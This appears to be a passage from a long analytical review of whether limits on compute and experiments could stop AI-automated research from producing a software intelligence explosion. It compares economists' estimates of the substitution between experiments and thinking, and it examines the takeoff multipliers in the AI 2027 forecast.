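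The published paper, Oberfield and Raval (2021), lowered the estimate for the sector from "about 0.7" to a range with 0.7 at the top. If a is 0.5, that range puts the ceiling between 2 and 5. Anyone who accepts the comparison with factories should expect a tighter limit than Epoch AI did.

Tom Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he describes as a rough research note. He could not tell where Epoch AI's "less than an order of magnitude" came from, and reconstructed the argument from the ceiling on the pace of progress. He rounds ρ to −0.4 and gets a maximum pace of about six times today's. But Epoch AI's claim concerns how much software can improve while progress accelerates, which is different from a limit on the pace.

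Combining the CES function with the idea production function gives a rough version of that second limit. Suppose the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to the efficiency of their software, while experiments stay fixed. Progress then accelerates only while λ times the share of thinking in research effort exceeds β. That share is the percentage by which effort rises when thinking rises by one per cent. It starts at 1 − a and falls as experiments become scarcer relative to thinking. Chan and colleagues estimated λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01 for AI software, and with those values the share has to stay above 72 per cent.

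At a = 0.25, the share starts at 75 per cent. If σ is 0.7, it falls below 72 per cent once software is about 1.4 times as efficient as at the start, which fits Epoch AI's claim well. But with the same a and ρ = −0.2, the lower end of the range Davidson favours, acceleration also stops early, once software is about 2.1 times as efficient. At a = 0.5, acceleration never begins for any ρ of zero or below.

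The exponents are uncertain, and the calculation assumes that better software does not reduce the compute experiments need, an assumption Davidson disputes. Still, it indicates that a higher ρ alone would not produce a software intelligence explosion.

Epoch AI adds that programmers have already automated much of their work, first with software libraries and lately with AI, yet science has not sped up dramatically. It regards this as weak evidence, and the table supports that judgement. A tenfold rise in thinking gives a speed-up of 2.4 at ρ = −0.4 and 3.2 at ρ = 0, and the two would differ even less if only programming were automated.

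### How far the estimates stretch

Davidson points out that economists typically estimate ρ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, while forecasts of AI research involve factors of thousands or millions. He also notes that economists chose the CES function for its convenient mathematics and have never tested it over such a range. The objection is sound because values of ρ that imply very different ceilings are almost indistinguishable in the range where economists have data, as the figures for a doubling show.

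If the formula is unreliable when thinking increases a thousandfold, the true gain could be smaller than it predicts as well as larger, so the objection does not favour fast progress in particular. The gain would be smaller if Trammell is right that research cannot be divided among ever more researchers. Davidson concludes only that forecasters should give less weight to the estimates.

Existing estimates also vary widely. Davidson says he has been told they range from −1.2 to −0.15 for ρ, or 0.45 to 0.87 for σ. Oberfield and Raval list other estimates of σ, mostly for whole economies, that range from 0.5 to 1.6, where any value of 1 or more means there is no ceiling. They explain that the estimates differ because, without further assumptions, economists can't tell from national statistics whether machinery per worker rose because of higher wages or a new technology that favours machines.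 Their comparison of plants in different areas avoids part of this problem, which makes 0.5 to 0.7 one of the better-founded estimates for manufacturing, though not for research.

### Substitution over longer periods

Most estimates measure substitution within a few years. Davidson argues that substitution is easier over longer periods, and that the Cobb-Douglas function, with ρ = 0, describes long-run economic growth well. His explanation, taken from the economist Charles Jones, is that when workers suddenly become plentiful, firms at first lack the machines to employ them productively, but later invent methods that suit the new mix of workers and machines. AI systems that think very quickly might reorganise research in the same way within days or weeks, so the easier long-run substitution would be possible almost at once.

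Oberfield and Raval partly support this. When they allow firms to develop new technology in response to wages, σ lies between their main estimate and 1, so the long-run value is higher but may still be below 1. Their main estimate already reflects slow adjustment, since it compares places whose wages differ persistently.

The claim about speed is more doubtful. Finding a way to do AI research with fewer experiments is itself a research problem, and checking that the new method works takes experiments. If these take weeks on a large cluster of chips, the reorganisation cannot finish in days, however fast the AI thinks. Davidson's argument would hold best for changes that can be tested quickly with little compute, such as better scheduling of existing runs.

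Davidson also gives a limiting case, which he credits to Ryan Greenblatt. With unlimited AI researchers, some could carry out a computational experiment by working through a neural network's arithmetic in their heads. If that is possible in principle, no negative ρ can be exactly right in the limit. Davidson says it would not be feasible in practice. A further difficulty is that AI researchers run on chips too. A chip running an AI that does arithmetic in words performs far less arithmetic than the same chip doing it directly, so the example only works if the supply of thinking does not depend on the supply of chips.

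### Better researchers and other routes

Economic estimates of ρ describe the effect of adding workers, whereas AI could supply smarter and faster ones. Davidson cites a survey by Kokotajlo and Lifland in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone in their field were as good as the best employee instead of the median one. The median answer was six times.

That answer is hard to reconcile with ρ = −0.4 and a = 0.5, where even unlimited labour gives at most a 5.7-fold gain. At ρ = −0.3, a sixfold gain would require the improvement in quality to be worth about 380 times as many median researchers, and at ρ = 0 it would require 36 times as many. If the researchers guessed well, then either ρ is close to zero or better researchers do something that more researchers cannot, such as choosing experiments that reveal more. The CES function would represent the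 second possibility as a larger K, because each experiment would be worth more. However, only eight researchers answered, and none of them has seen the situation they were guessing about.

Davidson also argues that the CES function models research as limited by its scarcest input, whereas AI developers may have several routes to better AI and need only one that works. They might extrapolate from small experiments, improve the software around a model, or have AI systems generate better training data. They would choose the route that made the best use of plentiful thinking, so the relevant ρ would be that of the most favourable route.

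In manufacturing, customers can also switch between plants that use different mixes of machines and workers. Oberfield and Raval find that this switching accounts for only about a third of all substitution and raises σ from 0.3–0.5 to 0.5–0.7. Because σ is still below 1, output still has a ceiling when one input is fixed. AI research might do better if one route to progress needed hardly any experiments, but Davidson does not show that such a route exists.

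### Arguing from an implausible ceiling

Davidson chooses ρ mainly by judging which ceilings on the speed of AI software progress are plausible. He finds it implausible that unlimited numbers of superintelligent researchers could speed up progress by at most ten times, and somewhat implausible that the limit is below thirty. Ceilings of 10 and 32 correspond to ρ of −0.3 and −0.2, so he rejects nearly all the economic estimates and concludes that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0.

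A forecaster who then uses the range for ρ as evidence that progress could go thirty times faster is reasoning in a circle, because the range comes from a guess about the maximum pace, and −0.2 is the value that gives a ceiling of 32. The formula does add a path for how the speed-up approaches the maximum, but that path depends on the CES function holding far outside the data, and Davidson himself doubts that it does.

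Anyone with separate grounds for a ceiling above ten has grounds for thinking that σ is above 0.7 in AI research, so the argument is not circular as a criticism of Epoch AI's borrowed figure. Davidson bases his view on conversations with AI researchers and a list of what they could do with abundant thinking. They could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early, design better ones, optimise every part of the software and come up with much better ideas for algorithms. He observes that a washing-machine factory has few equivalent options, and in particular nothing like running a smaller experiment.

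The list is persuasive about the direction of the difference but includes no estimates of its size, and there is evidence against one item. A team at the University of Chicago's XLab, writing for Epoch AI, reviewed past algorithmic advances and ran small tests. They found that researchers needed large amounts of computing power to develop and validate the largest advances, and could not simply scale them up from smaller versions.

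Intuition may also be a poor guide to the maximum speed because the situation it describes is so remote from experience. Researchers are probably better at judging how much faster a laboratory would progress with a thousand times as much thinking and the same chips. If a is 0.5, a sevenfold speedup would suggest a ρ of −0.3, and a thirtyfold speedup would suggest a ρ of 0. Davidson recognises that a sceptic can reject his intuition and accept that the maximum speed is low.

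He thinks the difference between a substitution parameter of −0.2 and one of 0 matters little until cognitive labour has grown about 100,000-fold. By the standard test, it matters sooner. When cognitive labour grows 1,000-fold, research speeds up 10.4-fold at −0.2 and 31.6-fold at 0. At 100,000-fold, the speed-ups are about 20-fold and 316-fold.

Davidson's overall forecast is closer to Epoch AI's than the exchange suggests. Eth and Davidson's earlier report for Forethought in effect used ρ = 0, which Davidson now thinks is probably a bit too high. He puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10 to 40 per cent, defining it as a gain equivalent to 100,000 times more training compute within a year and without new hardware. Epoch AI calls such an outcome unlikely by default, and Davidson says he is unsure whether he and Epoch AI disagree.

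### Estimates for research itself

Economists have also estimated σ between research equipment and research workers, which is closer to the trade-off between experiments and thinking than estimates from factories are. *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function* (Growiec, McAdam and Mućk, 2023) fits a CES function to American data from 1968 to 2019. Output is the number of new patent applications. Research capital is the accumulated stock of past research investment, including computers and telescopes, and loses 15 per cent of its value a year. Research labour is the hours worked by scientists, engineers, technicians and people in similar occupations.

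Growiec and colleagues put σ at 0.7 to 0.8. The two versions that fit the data best give 0.79 and 0.76, close to the value that produces a ceiling of ten when a is 0.5. In one, they set the weight on research capital at a third, capital's typical share in the whole economy, because they had no reliable data for research. In the other, they estimated the weight from the data and got 0.42.

| Version | σ | Weight on research capital | Ceiling | Standard test |
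|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight set at one third | 0.793 | 0.333 | about 67 | about 23 |
| Weight estimated from the data | 0.760 | 0.418 | about 16 | about 10 |

The ceilings differ fourfold mainly because the weights differ, since the estimates of σ are only 0.03 apart. The weight of 0.42 is also uncertain, with a standard error of 0.12. Raising or lowering it by that amount, with σ unchanged, gives ceilings from 7 to 47. These ceilings are relative to average conditions over the fifty years, and would be lower today if research equipment has become scarcer relative to researchers.

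The estimates depend on assumptions about how productivity changed over the period. The preferred versions assume that researchers became steadily more productive and that the productivity of equipment moved in long waves. Simpler assumptions gave values of σ from 0.74 to 2.5 but fitted the data worse. Growiec and colleagues also measured output in two other ways. With the growth of total factor productivity, σ was 0.6 to 0.8, and with highly cited patents it was 0.5 to 0.8.

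Their explanation for slowing progress also matters for forecasts. Research equipment grew by 3.4 per cent a year, faster than the 2.1 per cent for researchers, but once they allowed for changes in productivity, equipment lagged behind. They conclude that researchers lack enough of the sophisticated equipment needed to find ideas, and that ideas themselves may not be getting harder to find. If so, part of the effect assigned to β in the idea production function is due to a shortage of equipment. However, they reached this conclusion by using patents to measure ideas. When they used total factor productivity instead, they found that the productivity of researchers fell by about 2.5 per cent a year, which is consistent with the claim that ideas are getting harder to find.

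None of this describes AI research, where the equipment is chips and the workers may soon be AI systems running on them. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, and its estimate depends on what counts as an experiment.

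## Whether AI research is limited by computing power or by the number of large experiments

Whitfill and Wu count the experiments an AI company can run in two ways. The first is research compute, the amount of calculation the company's chips can do for experiments in a given time. The second is the number of near-frontier experiments, which is research compute divided by the size of the largest training run.

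A company's computing power can grow while the number of large experiments it can run falls. If its research chips can do 100 units of calculation a month and its largest training run takes 10, it can run ten experiments of that size a month. If a year later its chips can do 200 units and its largest run takes 40, it can run only five experiments of the new size a month.

Researchers also learn from smaller runs, so Whitfill and Wu multiply the number of near-frontier experiments by a factor x. If runs a thousandth of the size were just as informative, x would be 1,000. As long as x stays constant, it does not affect their conclusions.

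The choice of unit matters most when algorithms improve. If a new algorithm halves the compute it takes to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many of last year's experiments. But companies usually use such gains to train a more capable model with as much compute as before. An experiment close to the size of that model then takes as much compute as it did before, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same. A company could run more of them by keeping its largest model at the same ability and training it with less and less compute, but the AI systems doing its research would not become more capable in the meantime.

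### Conditions for a software intelligence explosion

Whitfill and Wu ask when better software alone could make AI progress accelerate without limit. They put the CES function inside the idea production function:

growth rate of A = θ × F(K, L)^λ × A^(−β)

A is the efficiency of AI software, θ is a constant, F is the CES function and K is either measure of experiments. Cognitive labour, L, consists of human and AI researchers:

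L = H + A × N

H is the number of human researchers, and N is the number of AI researchers the company can run at the start. H and the stock of chips stay fixed, so only better software can add AI researchers.

| σ | Progress accelerates without limit if | With λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | β < 0 | No |
| Exactly 1 | (1 − a) × λ > β | Only if a is below 0.28 |
| Above 1 | λ > β | Yes |

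When σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, so progress eventually slows as ideas get harder to find. Progress would avoid this slowdown only if β were negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find. A constant number of human researchers could then cause an explosion without any AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. When σ is above 1, research comes to depend almost entirely on thinking, and the weight on experiments drops out of the condition.

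The last column uses the averages that Chan and colleagues calculated for AI software, although Whitfill and Wu assume that λ is at most 1. The conditions describe the long run, and progress may behave differently before then. With these exponents and with σ = 2.58 and a = 0.5, progress would slow at first, even if AI did all the thinking, and would accelerate only once software was about 4.7 times as efficient as at the start.

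The conditions also assume that better software leaves K unchanged. If it instead reduced the compute needed for an experiment as fast as the compute needed to run an AI researcher, K and L would both double whenever A doubled, and so would research effort, whatever the value of σ. The condition would then be λ > β in every row of the table. A σ below 1 therefore rules out an explosion only if better software does little to increase the number of experiments that can be run, as is the case for near-frontier experiments.

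In practice, the two rates probably differ. Many experiments are training runs, while AI systems doing research use chips to run a finished model, and an algorithm may improve the efficiency of training much more than that of running a model, or the reverse. If σ is below 1, the input that grows more slowly determines how fast research progresses.

### Estimates from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu estimate σ from how much more research compute per employee companies used as chips became cheaper relative to staff. They assume the companies spend their research budgets efficiently. The data cover 27 firm-years (one company in one year) from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

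With raw research compute as the input, the estimated σ is 2.58, so companies can easily replace experiments with thinking. With near-frontier experiments as the input, the estimate is −0.10. σ cannot be negative in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra thinking achieves nothing unless the number of experiments also grows.

The same spending can produce both a high and a low estimate of σ. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and a company increases its compute per employee 300-fold. Compute use has risen far more than its price has fallen, which implies a σ of about 2.5. Now suppose the company's largest training run grew a thousandfold over the same period. An experiment at the largest scale then costs a hundred times as much as before relative to wages, because it takes a thousand times as much compute at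 a tenth of the price. The number of such experiments per employee has fallen only about threefold despite that increase in cost, which implies a σ of about 0.26.

Companies may have increased compute per employee for reasons other than cheaper chips. They learned that larger models work better, and investors gave them the money to train such models. The raw-compute version attributes the whole increase to cheaper chips, so its σ is probably too high. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that growth in training compute explains much of the variation in their data.

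Whitfill and Wu's weakest figure is research compute. According to a press report, OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and they apply that ratio to every company and year. This in effect assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. They warn that the frontier estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed a lot.

The ratio may be wrong even for OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs took 10 per cent of the company's research and development compute that year and experiments 90 per cent. Experiments would then have used nine times as much compute as final training, instead of a third as much. Part of the gap may come from definitions, since this estimate counts every training run that did not directly shape a released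 model as an experiment. An error of the same size in every year would not change σ, but σ would change if the ratio drifted over the decade.

The fixed ratio also weakens the frontier estimate, which Whitfill and Wu get by relating research compute per employee to relative prices and training compute. Because they calculated research compute as a third of training compute, training compute is on both sides of the equation. This is largely why the equation explains 98 per cent of the variation. It also means that the resulting σ depends only on how the number of employees moved with relative prices, after controlling for training compute.

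For the same reason, Whitfill and Wu conclude that it is not obvious which version is correct. They point out that if the raw-compute version were right, adding training compute to the equation should not change σ. But if the one-third ratio is wrong, training compute would look important even if the raw-compute version were right.

The other data are rough too. Staff numbers include people in operations and sales. Company accounts give wages for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018, and the rest come from sources such as job advertisements and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu also had to guess which chips each company used in each year. They repeated the estimates with parts of the data left out and with other methods:

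| Data or method | σ, raw compute | Standard test, raw compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 27 firm-years | 2.58 | about 330 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | about 160 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | about 330 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | about 300 | −0.01 |
| Local wages used to isolate price changes | 2.77 | about 340 | 0.13 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | about 16 | −0.13 |

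The third column gives the speed-up in the standard test when a is 0.5 and there is no parallelisation penalty. For near-frontier experiments, the same test gives a speed-up of at most 1.1 in every row.

A σ of 0.89 is below 1, where Whitfill and Wu's own conditions rule out an explosion, and it cuts the speed-up in the standard test from about 330 to 16. They nevertheless describe all these results as qualitatively similar. The frontier result is steadier but imprecise. After allowing for errors in the data, they give it a standard error of 0.42, so the usual 95 per cent range extends to about 0.7, the figure Epoch AI took from estimates for factories.

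### Whether large experiments have already become scarcer

In his research note on compute bottlenecks, Davidson disputes the view that the number of near-frontier experiments limits AI research. He argues that these experiments became scarcer over about a decade, yet algorithms kept improving at the same pace. If the experiments were the bottleneck, progress should have slowed.

The available growth rates are consistent with near-frontier experiments becoming scarcer. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the compute used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, while the stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If research compute grew as fast as the stock of chips, and both rates held for ten years, the number of near-frontier experiments fell 7- to 60-fold. But there is no published record of research compute over the decade, and the fixed ratio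 that Whitfill and Wu assume would mean that the number did not fall.

Suppose that the number of near-frontier experiments fell 20-fold while the number of researchers rose 100-fold. If a was 0.5 at the start, research effort would have roughly doubled under the Cobb-Douglas function. It would have fallen to less than a quarter of its old level if σ was 0.7, and to a tenth if σ was 0.5. Neither fall fits a decade of steady progress, especially if ideas were getting harder to find.

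A σ near zero is hard to defend even if the number of experiments stayed constant. Research effort would not have grown while experiments were the limit, so steady progress would require a β of zero, but Chan and colleagues estimate it at about 1.

Davidson's argument is weaker if experiments were plentiful at the start. If a was only 0.005 then, the same changes would have raised research effort ninefold over the decade, even at a σ of 0.5. But by the end, a would have reached 0.91, and unlimited thinking could add only about 10 per cent more. A decade of steady progress is therefore compatible with a bottleneck that has only recently become severe.

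Researchers may also have learned to extrapolate better from small runs, which would raise x. This would support Davidson's view, because better extrapolation comes from thinking. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models and may find ways to do it better.

Other evidence suggests that researchers miss a lot when they run only small experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a study in which researchers retrained older kinds of model with and without particular innovations. The researchers accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Innovations whose benefit depends on the size of the model contributed a factor of 2,700, and all the others together contributed a factor of only 2.6. A researcher who tested the size-dependent innovations only on small models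 would have underestimated most of them.

This could also explain the steady progress. Algorithms may have kept improving because growing training runs made new kinds of improvement possible. In a software intelligence explosion the stock of chips is fixed, so that source of progress would run out.

Davidson's argument is therefore good evidence that large experiments did not limit research throughout the decade. It is much weaker evidence on whether they limit research now, or would if thinking became a thousand times more plentiful.

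### How later estimates treat experiments

A forecaster who cannot choose between the two versions might take the middle case, σ = 1. The condition for an explosion is then that (1 − a) × λ/β exceeds 1, where 1 − a is the weight on thinking. For three subfields of AI, Chan and colleagues report central estimates of λ/β between 1.2 and 1.9, which are all above 1 if thinking is the only input. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing models. If companies divide their spending efficiently, 1 − a is also about a third.

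Counting compute therefore cuts the returns to software research to about a third, between 0.4 and 0.6, which is well below the threshold. The upper ends of the 90 per cent ranges for the three subfields also fall, from 2.1, 2.7 and 3.2 to 0.7, 0.9 and 1.1.

Chan and colleagues leave out compute when they calculate how soon progress could become ten times faster. With a at two-thirds, each doubling of software efficiency would take 46 per cent longer than the one before, and nine doublings would take about 23 years instead of 17 months. Both figures start from today's pace and ignore any jump when AI first takes over the research. They call the evidence on compute mixed. They read the available data as ruling out an explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but say it is unclear whether experiments need to.

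Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists from METR and several universities, avoid choosing a formula for how thinking and experiments combine. They ask how much the current gain from better AI feeds back into research. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. In their calibration, tripling software efficiency raises the index by about seven points. Research effort must also triple to produce the next tripling in the same time. Each point on the index therefore has to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent for progress to sustain itself without more people or chips.

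Cunningham and colleagues estimate, from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, that each point has recently raised productivity by about 9 per cent. At that rate, an increase of seven points would less than double research effort, so progress would slow if people and chips stayed fixed. They add that the gain per point has been rising and could cross the threshold soon.

The threshold is sensitive to the assumed growth rates. Cunningham and colleagues assume that software efficiency and research effort both triple every year. They also list an estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year when all stages of development are counted. With their other figures unchanged, this would lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, below their estimate of the current gain. If research effort were growing fivefold a year, the threshold would rise to about 23 per cent. Faster growth in effort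 is plausible, because OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

The 9 per cent is hard to reconcile with another part of the paper. There, Cunningham and colleagues calculate the gain per point by multiplying the share of research spending that pays for running AI researchers by the value of a more capable model relative to more copies of the old one. They put that relative value at 0.15 to 0.3, based on older studies. A gain of 9 per cent would then mean that running AI researchers takes 30 to 60 per cent of research spending, yet they assume that the share is still low. The 15 per cent threshold would require a share of at least half, which would leave less of the budget for experiments.

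In this framework, a shortage of experiments would appear as a falling gain per point. Cunningham and colleagues describe the evidence on how fast the gain would fall as inconclusive. Whitfill and Wu, who produced that evidence, are among the paper's nine authors. In a note published by METR, two of the nine call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

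Tadepalli divides research into many tasks and finds that an explosion occurs only if AI becomes able to do new research tasks fast enough and also becomes cheaper to run fast enough on the tasks it can already do. Tadepalli expresses each requirement as a return that must exceed 1. The return for new tasks is 3.45, based on the growing length of the tasks AI can complete. The return for cheaper AI is only 1.07, the ratio of annual growth in efficiency (0.92 on a logarithmic scale) to annual growth in the number of researchers (0.86). Tadepalli then draws 200,000 combinations of plausible values, and an explosion occurs in 49 per cent of them.

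Tadepalli stresses that the 49 per cent is not a probability, and the model leaves out the compute used for experiments. Adding experiments as an input with a σ below 1 would create a third requirement, that the supply of experiments also grows fast enough. If better software made experiments cheaper at the same rate as AI researchers, this requirement would be the same as the one for cheaper AI, and the result would still be 49 per cent. If research needs near-frontier experiments and better software does not make them cheaper, the result would be zero.

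All these calculations hold the number of chips fixed, but a company with better AI can earn more and buy more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes this feedback. In its simulation, growth becomes explosive within six years if AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the research in other sectors. This path is slower than a software intelligence explosion because building chips takes time, but it does not depend on replacing experiments with thinking.

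### Tests that AI companies could run

Only AI companies have the data to settle whether computing power or the number of large experiments is the right unit. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company could give its teams randomly chosen amounts of staff time and computing power and compare their progress. Since this would be expensive, they propose varying the amount of AI labour instead of human labour. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

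The managers' answers would help measure *a*, but a doubling is too small to distinguish most values of σ. The table shows the speed-up when thinking increases and experiments stay fixed, with *a* set to 0.5.

| σ | Thinking × 2 | Thinking × 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.47 | 35 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 10 |
| 0.77 | 1.39 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 2.0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

A hundredfold increase in labour would separate these values clearly. This is not feasible with human researchers but is possible with AI agents if the teams start small. Some teams would get a hundred times as much AI labour and the same compute, and others would get a hundred times as much of both. The second group is necessary because a hundred agents may duplicate one another's work, which could be mistaken for a shortage of experiments. If teams with a hundred times as much of both progress less than a hundred times faster, the shortfall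 measures the parallelisation penalty.

To find out which unit is right, the company would also have to vary the size of the model that teams try to improve. Teams with equal compute and AI labour could work on either a small model or one that takes ten times as much compute to train. If raw compute is the right unit, both groups should progress about equally fast. If the number of near-frontier experiments matters instead, the teams with the larger model should progress as though they had a tenth as many experiments. An improvement should count only if it works at the team's assigned model size, so that teams get credit for extrapolating from smaller runs only when the extrapolation succeeds.

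Such a trial could give a misleading result if it were short and had few teams, because a few large discoveries may account for much of the progress in algorithms. Its largest model would probably be much smaller than the company's best, because every full-size run delays a product. The result would also apply only to the AI systems available at the time, and better systems might learn more from small runs.

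Companies could also publish records they already have. The sizes of their experiments would be the most useful, because they would show how much research compute goes to runs near the frontier. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers. OpenAI's hundredfold shift towards AI coding is a crude version of the trial. If the company recorded how fast its algorithms improved before and after the shift, the comparison would give some idea of how much the extra thinking achieved, although new models and chips arrived during the same months.

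## Choosing better experiments: the AI 2027 forecast and its successor

An AI company with a fixed stock of chips can progress faster by choosing better experiments. Suppose a team has enough chips for ten training runs a month, and usually one of them leads to an improvement. A team that could tell beforehand which ideas would fail might find three improvements with the same ten runs. AI forecasters use the term "research taste" for skill at choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them.

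Forecasters who model taste separately put it outside the bracket of the CES function, as a factor T:

speed-up = T × [a K^ρ + (1 − a) L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

If ρ is negative and experiments, K, stay fixed, the bracketed part still has a ceiling, but T multiplies that ceiling. For example, if unlimited thinking could make research at most ten times faster, better taste that made every experiment six times as valuable would raise the limit to sixty times. With a = 0.5 and ρ = −0.3, the same improvement in taste would raise the result of the standard test from 6.8 to 41.

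The sixfold gain comes from the survey that Davidson used to argue against low estimates of ρ. The respondents were friends of Kokotajlo and Lifland, and all were current or former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They compared a company of top researchers with one of median researchers, and their median answer was 6.25. But the question covered all skills, including engineering, which the formula already counts in L. The median answer for taste alone was 3.25, which lowers the ceiling from 60 to about 33.

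Real companies already employ some excellent researchers, so Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that raising everyone to the level of the best would bring only half of the gain on a logarithmic scale, a factor of 2.5 instead of 6.25. The same adjustment reduces 3.25 to 1.8 and gives a ceiling of 18. A much higher ceiling requires AI with better taste than any human researcher.

### The four multipliers in AI 2027

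The takeoff forecast that Kokotajlo and Lifland published with AI 2027 in April 2025 has four milestones. The first is a superhuman coder. An AI company can use 5 per cent of its computing power to run 30 times as many of these agents as it has researchers, and each agent finishes coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best coder. The second is a superhuman AI researcher, which has the same advantage in numbers and speed and matches the best human at all parts of AI research. The third is a superintelligent AI researcher, which exceeds the best human researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median. The fourth is artificial superintelligence, which has a similar lead in every cognitive task.

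| Milestone | Speed-up of software progress | Years to the next milestone with human researchers only | Forecast years to the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 | 0.3 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 | 0.3 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 | 0.16 |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | | |

Kokotajlo and Lifland give these figures as medians and assume that the company gets no more computing power for training. They also give a 15 per cent chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher.

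Kokotajlo and Lifland reach the multiplier of 5 by listing what a company could do with almost unlimited coding. The largest gain, 1.5 to 3 times, comes from moving chips to whichever project matters most. Today a team given all the company's chips instead of a fifth of them might go only 1.5 times faster, because the chips would sit idle while it wrote code. If coding took no time, the team might go five times faster. Running smaller experiments multiplies speed by another 1.2 to 2, and so does avoiding waste, for instance by catching bugs before a run and stopping runs once the answer is clear. Testing more things in each experiment multiplies it by 1.1 to 1.5. They then reduce the total by up to a fifth because copies of one AI share its blind spots. The result is 5.8, which they round down to 5.

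The same method gave 417 for the superhuman AI researcher, which Kokotajlo and Lifland thought too high, so they relied on two other estimates. One assumes that everyone at the company thinks and works 30 times faster. Each person then has a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of work, which is how the forecast accounts for the supply of experiments. In a poll of six AI safety researchers, the median guess was that with a tenth of the computing power they would work at 60 per cent of their usual pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40 per cent, because AI companies depend more on large experiments, and extrapolated to 22 per cent for a thirtieth. Thirty times 22 per cent gives an estimate of about 7. Extrapolating from the poll's median in a similar way would give about 14.

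They multiply the 7 by three more guesses. Having thirty times as many researchers makes progress 3 times faster, and raising everyone to the level of the best adds the factor of 2.5. The loss of diversity reduces the product by between 5 and 75 per cent. The result is 26, with a 90 per cent range of 8 to 139.

The other estimate uses an earlier survey of five people who worked or had worked at leading AI companies. The interviewer asked how much faster AI would progress if each employee had 30 copies thinking 30 times faster. The answers ranged from 1.5 to 20 and averaged about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland double this, since only half of AI progress comes from software, and multiply by the same 2.5 to get about 24. They were surprised that the two estimates agreed. But the second leaves out the diversity lost by replacing varied employees with copies of the best ones, which would bring the estimate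 down to about 12.

The last two multipliers come from taste alone. The superintelligent researcher is two steps above the best human, and each step is as large as the one from the median human to the best. Each step multiplies the speedup by 3.25, so the two together give a factor of about 10 and raise the multiplier from 25 to 250. For artificial superintelligence, a similar calculation gives a further factor of 18, which Kokotajlo and Lifland reduce to 8 because they expect diminishing returns.

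Most of the forecast's speed depends on these two steps. In the forecast, humans working without AI would need 114 years to get from the superhuman researcher to artificial superintelligence. If taste stopped improving at the best human level and the multiplier stayed at 25, that work would take 4.6 years instead of about half a year.

At a multiplier of 2,000, a year's software progress would take less than four and a half hours. With a fixed stock of chips, the AI would have to learn as much from those hours of computing as human researchers learn from a year of it.

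Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that the best possible experiment selection is at least a thousand times better than that of the best humans. They doubt that the best living researcher is close to any limit, because the gap between median and top researchers is large and shows no sign of narrowing near the top. They guess that a population a thousand or a million times larger than the Earth's would include someone about ten times better, and that AI designs could go well beyond the range of human minds. This is a reasonable argument that the limit is above the human maximum, but it is weak evidence about where the limit is, because it extrapolates from a few informal answers to a range that nobody has observed.

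In December 2025 they added a disclaimer saying that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment" and is highly uncertain. They consider such judgment unavoidable because there is too little evidence to extrapolate conclusively. The simulation also treats the four multipliers as known, so its wide date ranges leave out one of the largest uncertainties.

### The objection from Amdahl's law

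Critics object that the AI 2027 forecast conflicts with Amdahl's law, because tasks that AI cannot speed up, such as gathering data from people, would limit the pace of research.

Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that this limits how fast researchers complete today's tasks, but progress also depends on which tasks they choose. They imagine an AI that is brilliant at selecting experiments and no help in carrying them out. If carrying them out takes half of researchers' time, Amdahl's law allows at most a doubling. Yet if the AI selects much better experiments, progress could more than double. Adding taste to the fixed-share formula makes the point explicit:

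speed-up = T / (s + (1 − s)/k)

With s at 50 per cent and unlimited k, the formula gives 2 without better taste and 6.5 if T is 3.25.

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that better choices reduce the need for the slow step by the same proportion as the need for everything else. An AI that avoids experiments that would fail needs less data per improvement if most human data goes into such experiments. But if every successful improvement needs its own batch of data, the AI still has to wait for each batch. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI-generated data to ease the shortage of human data.

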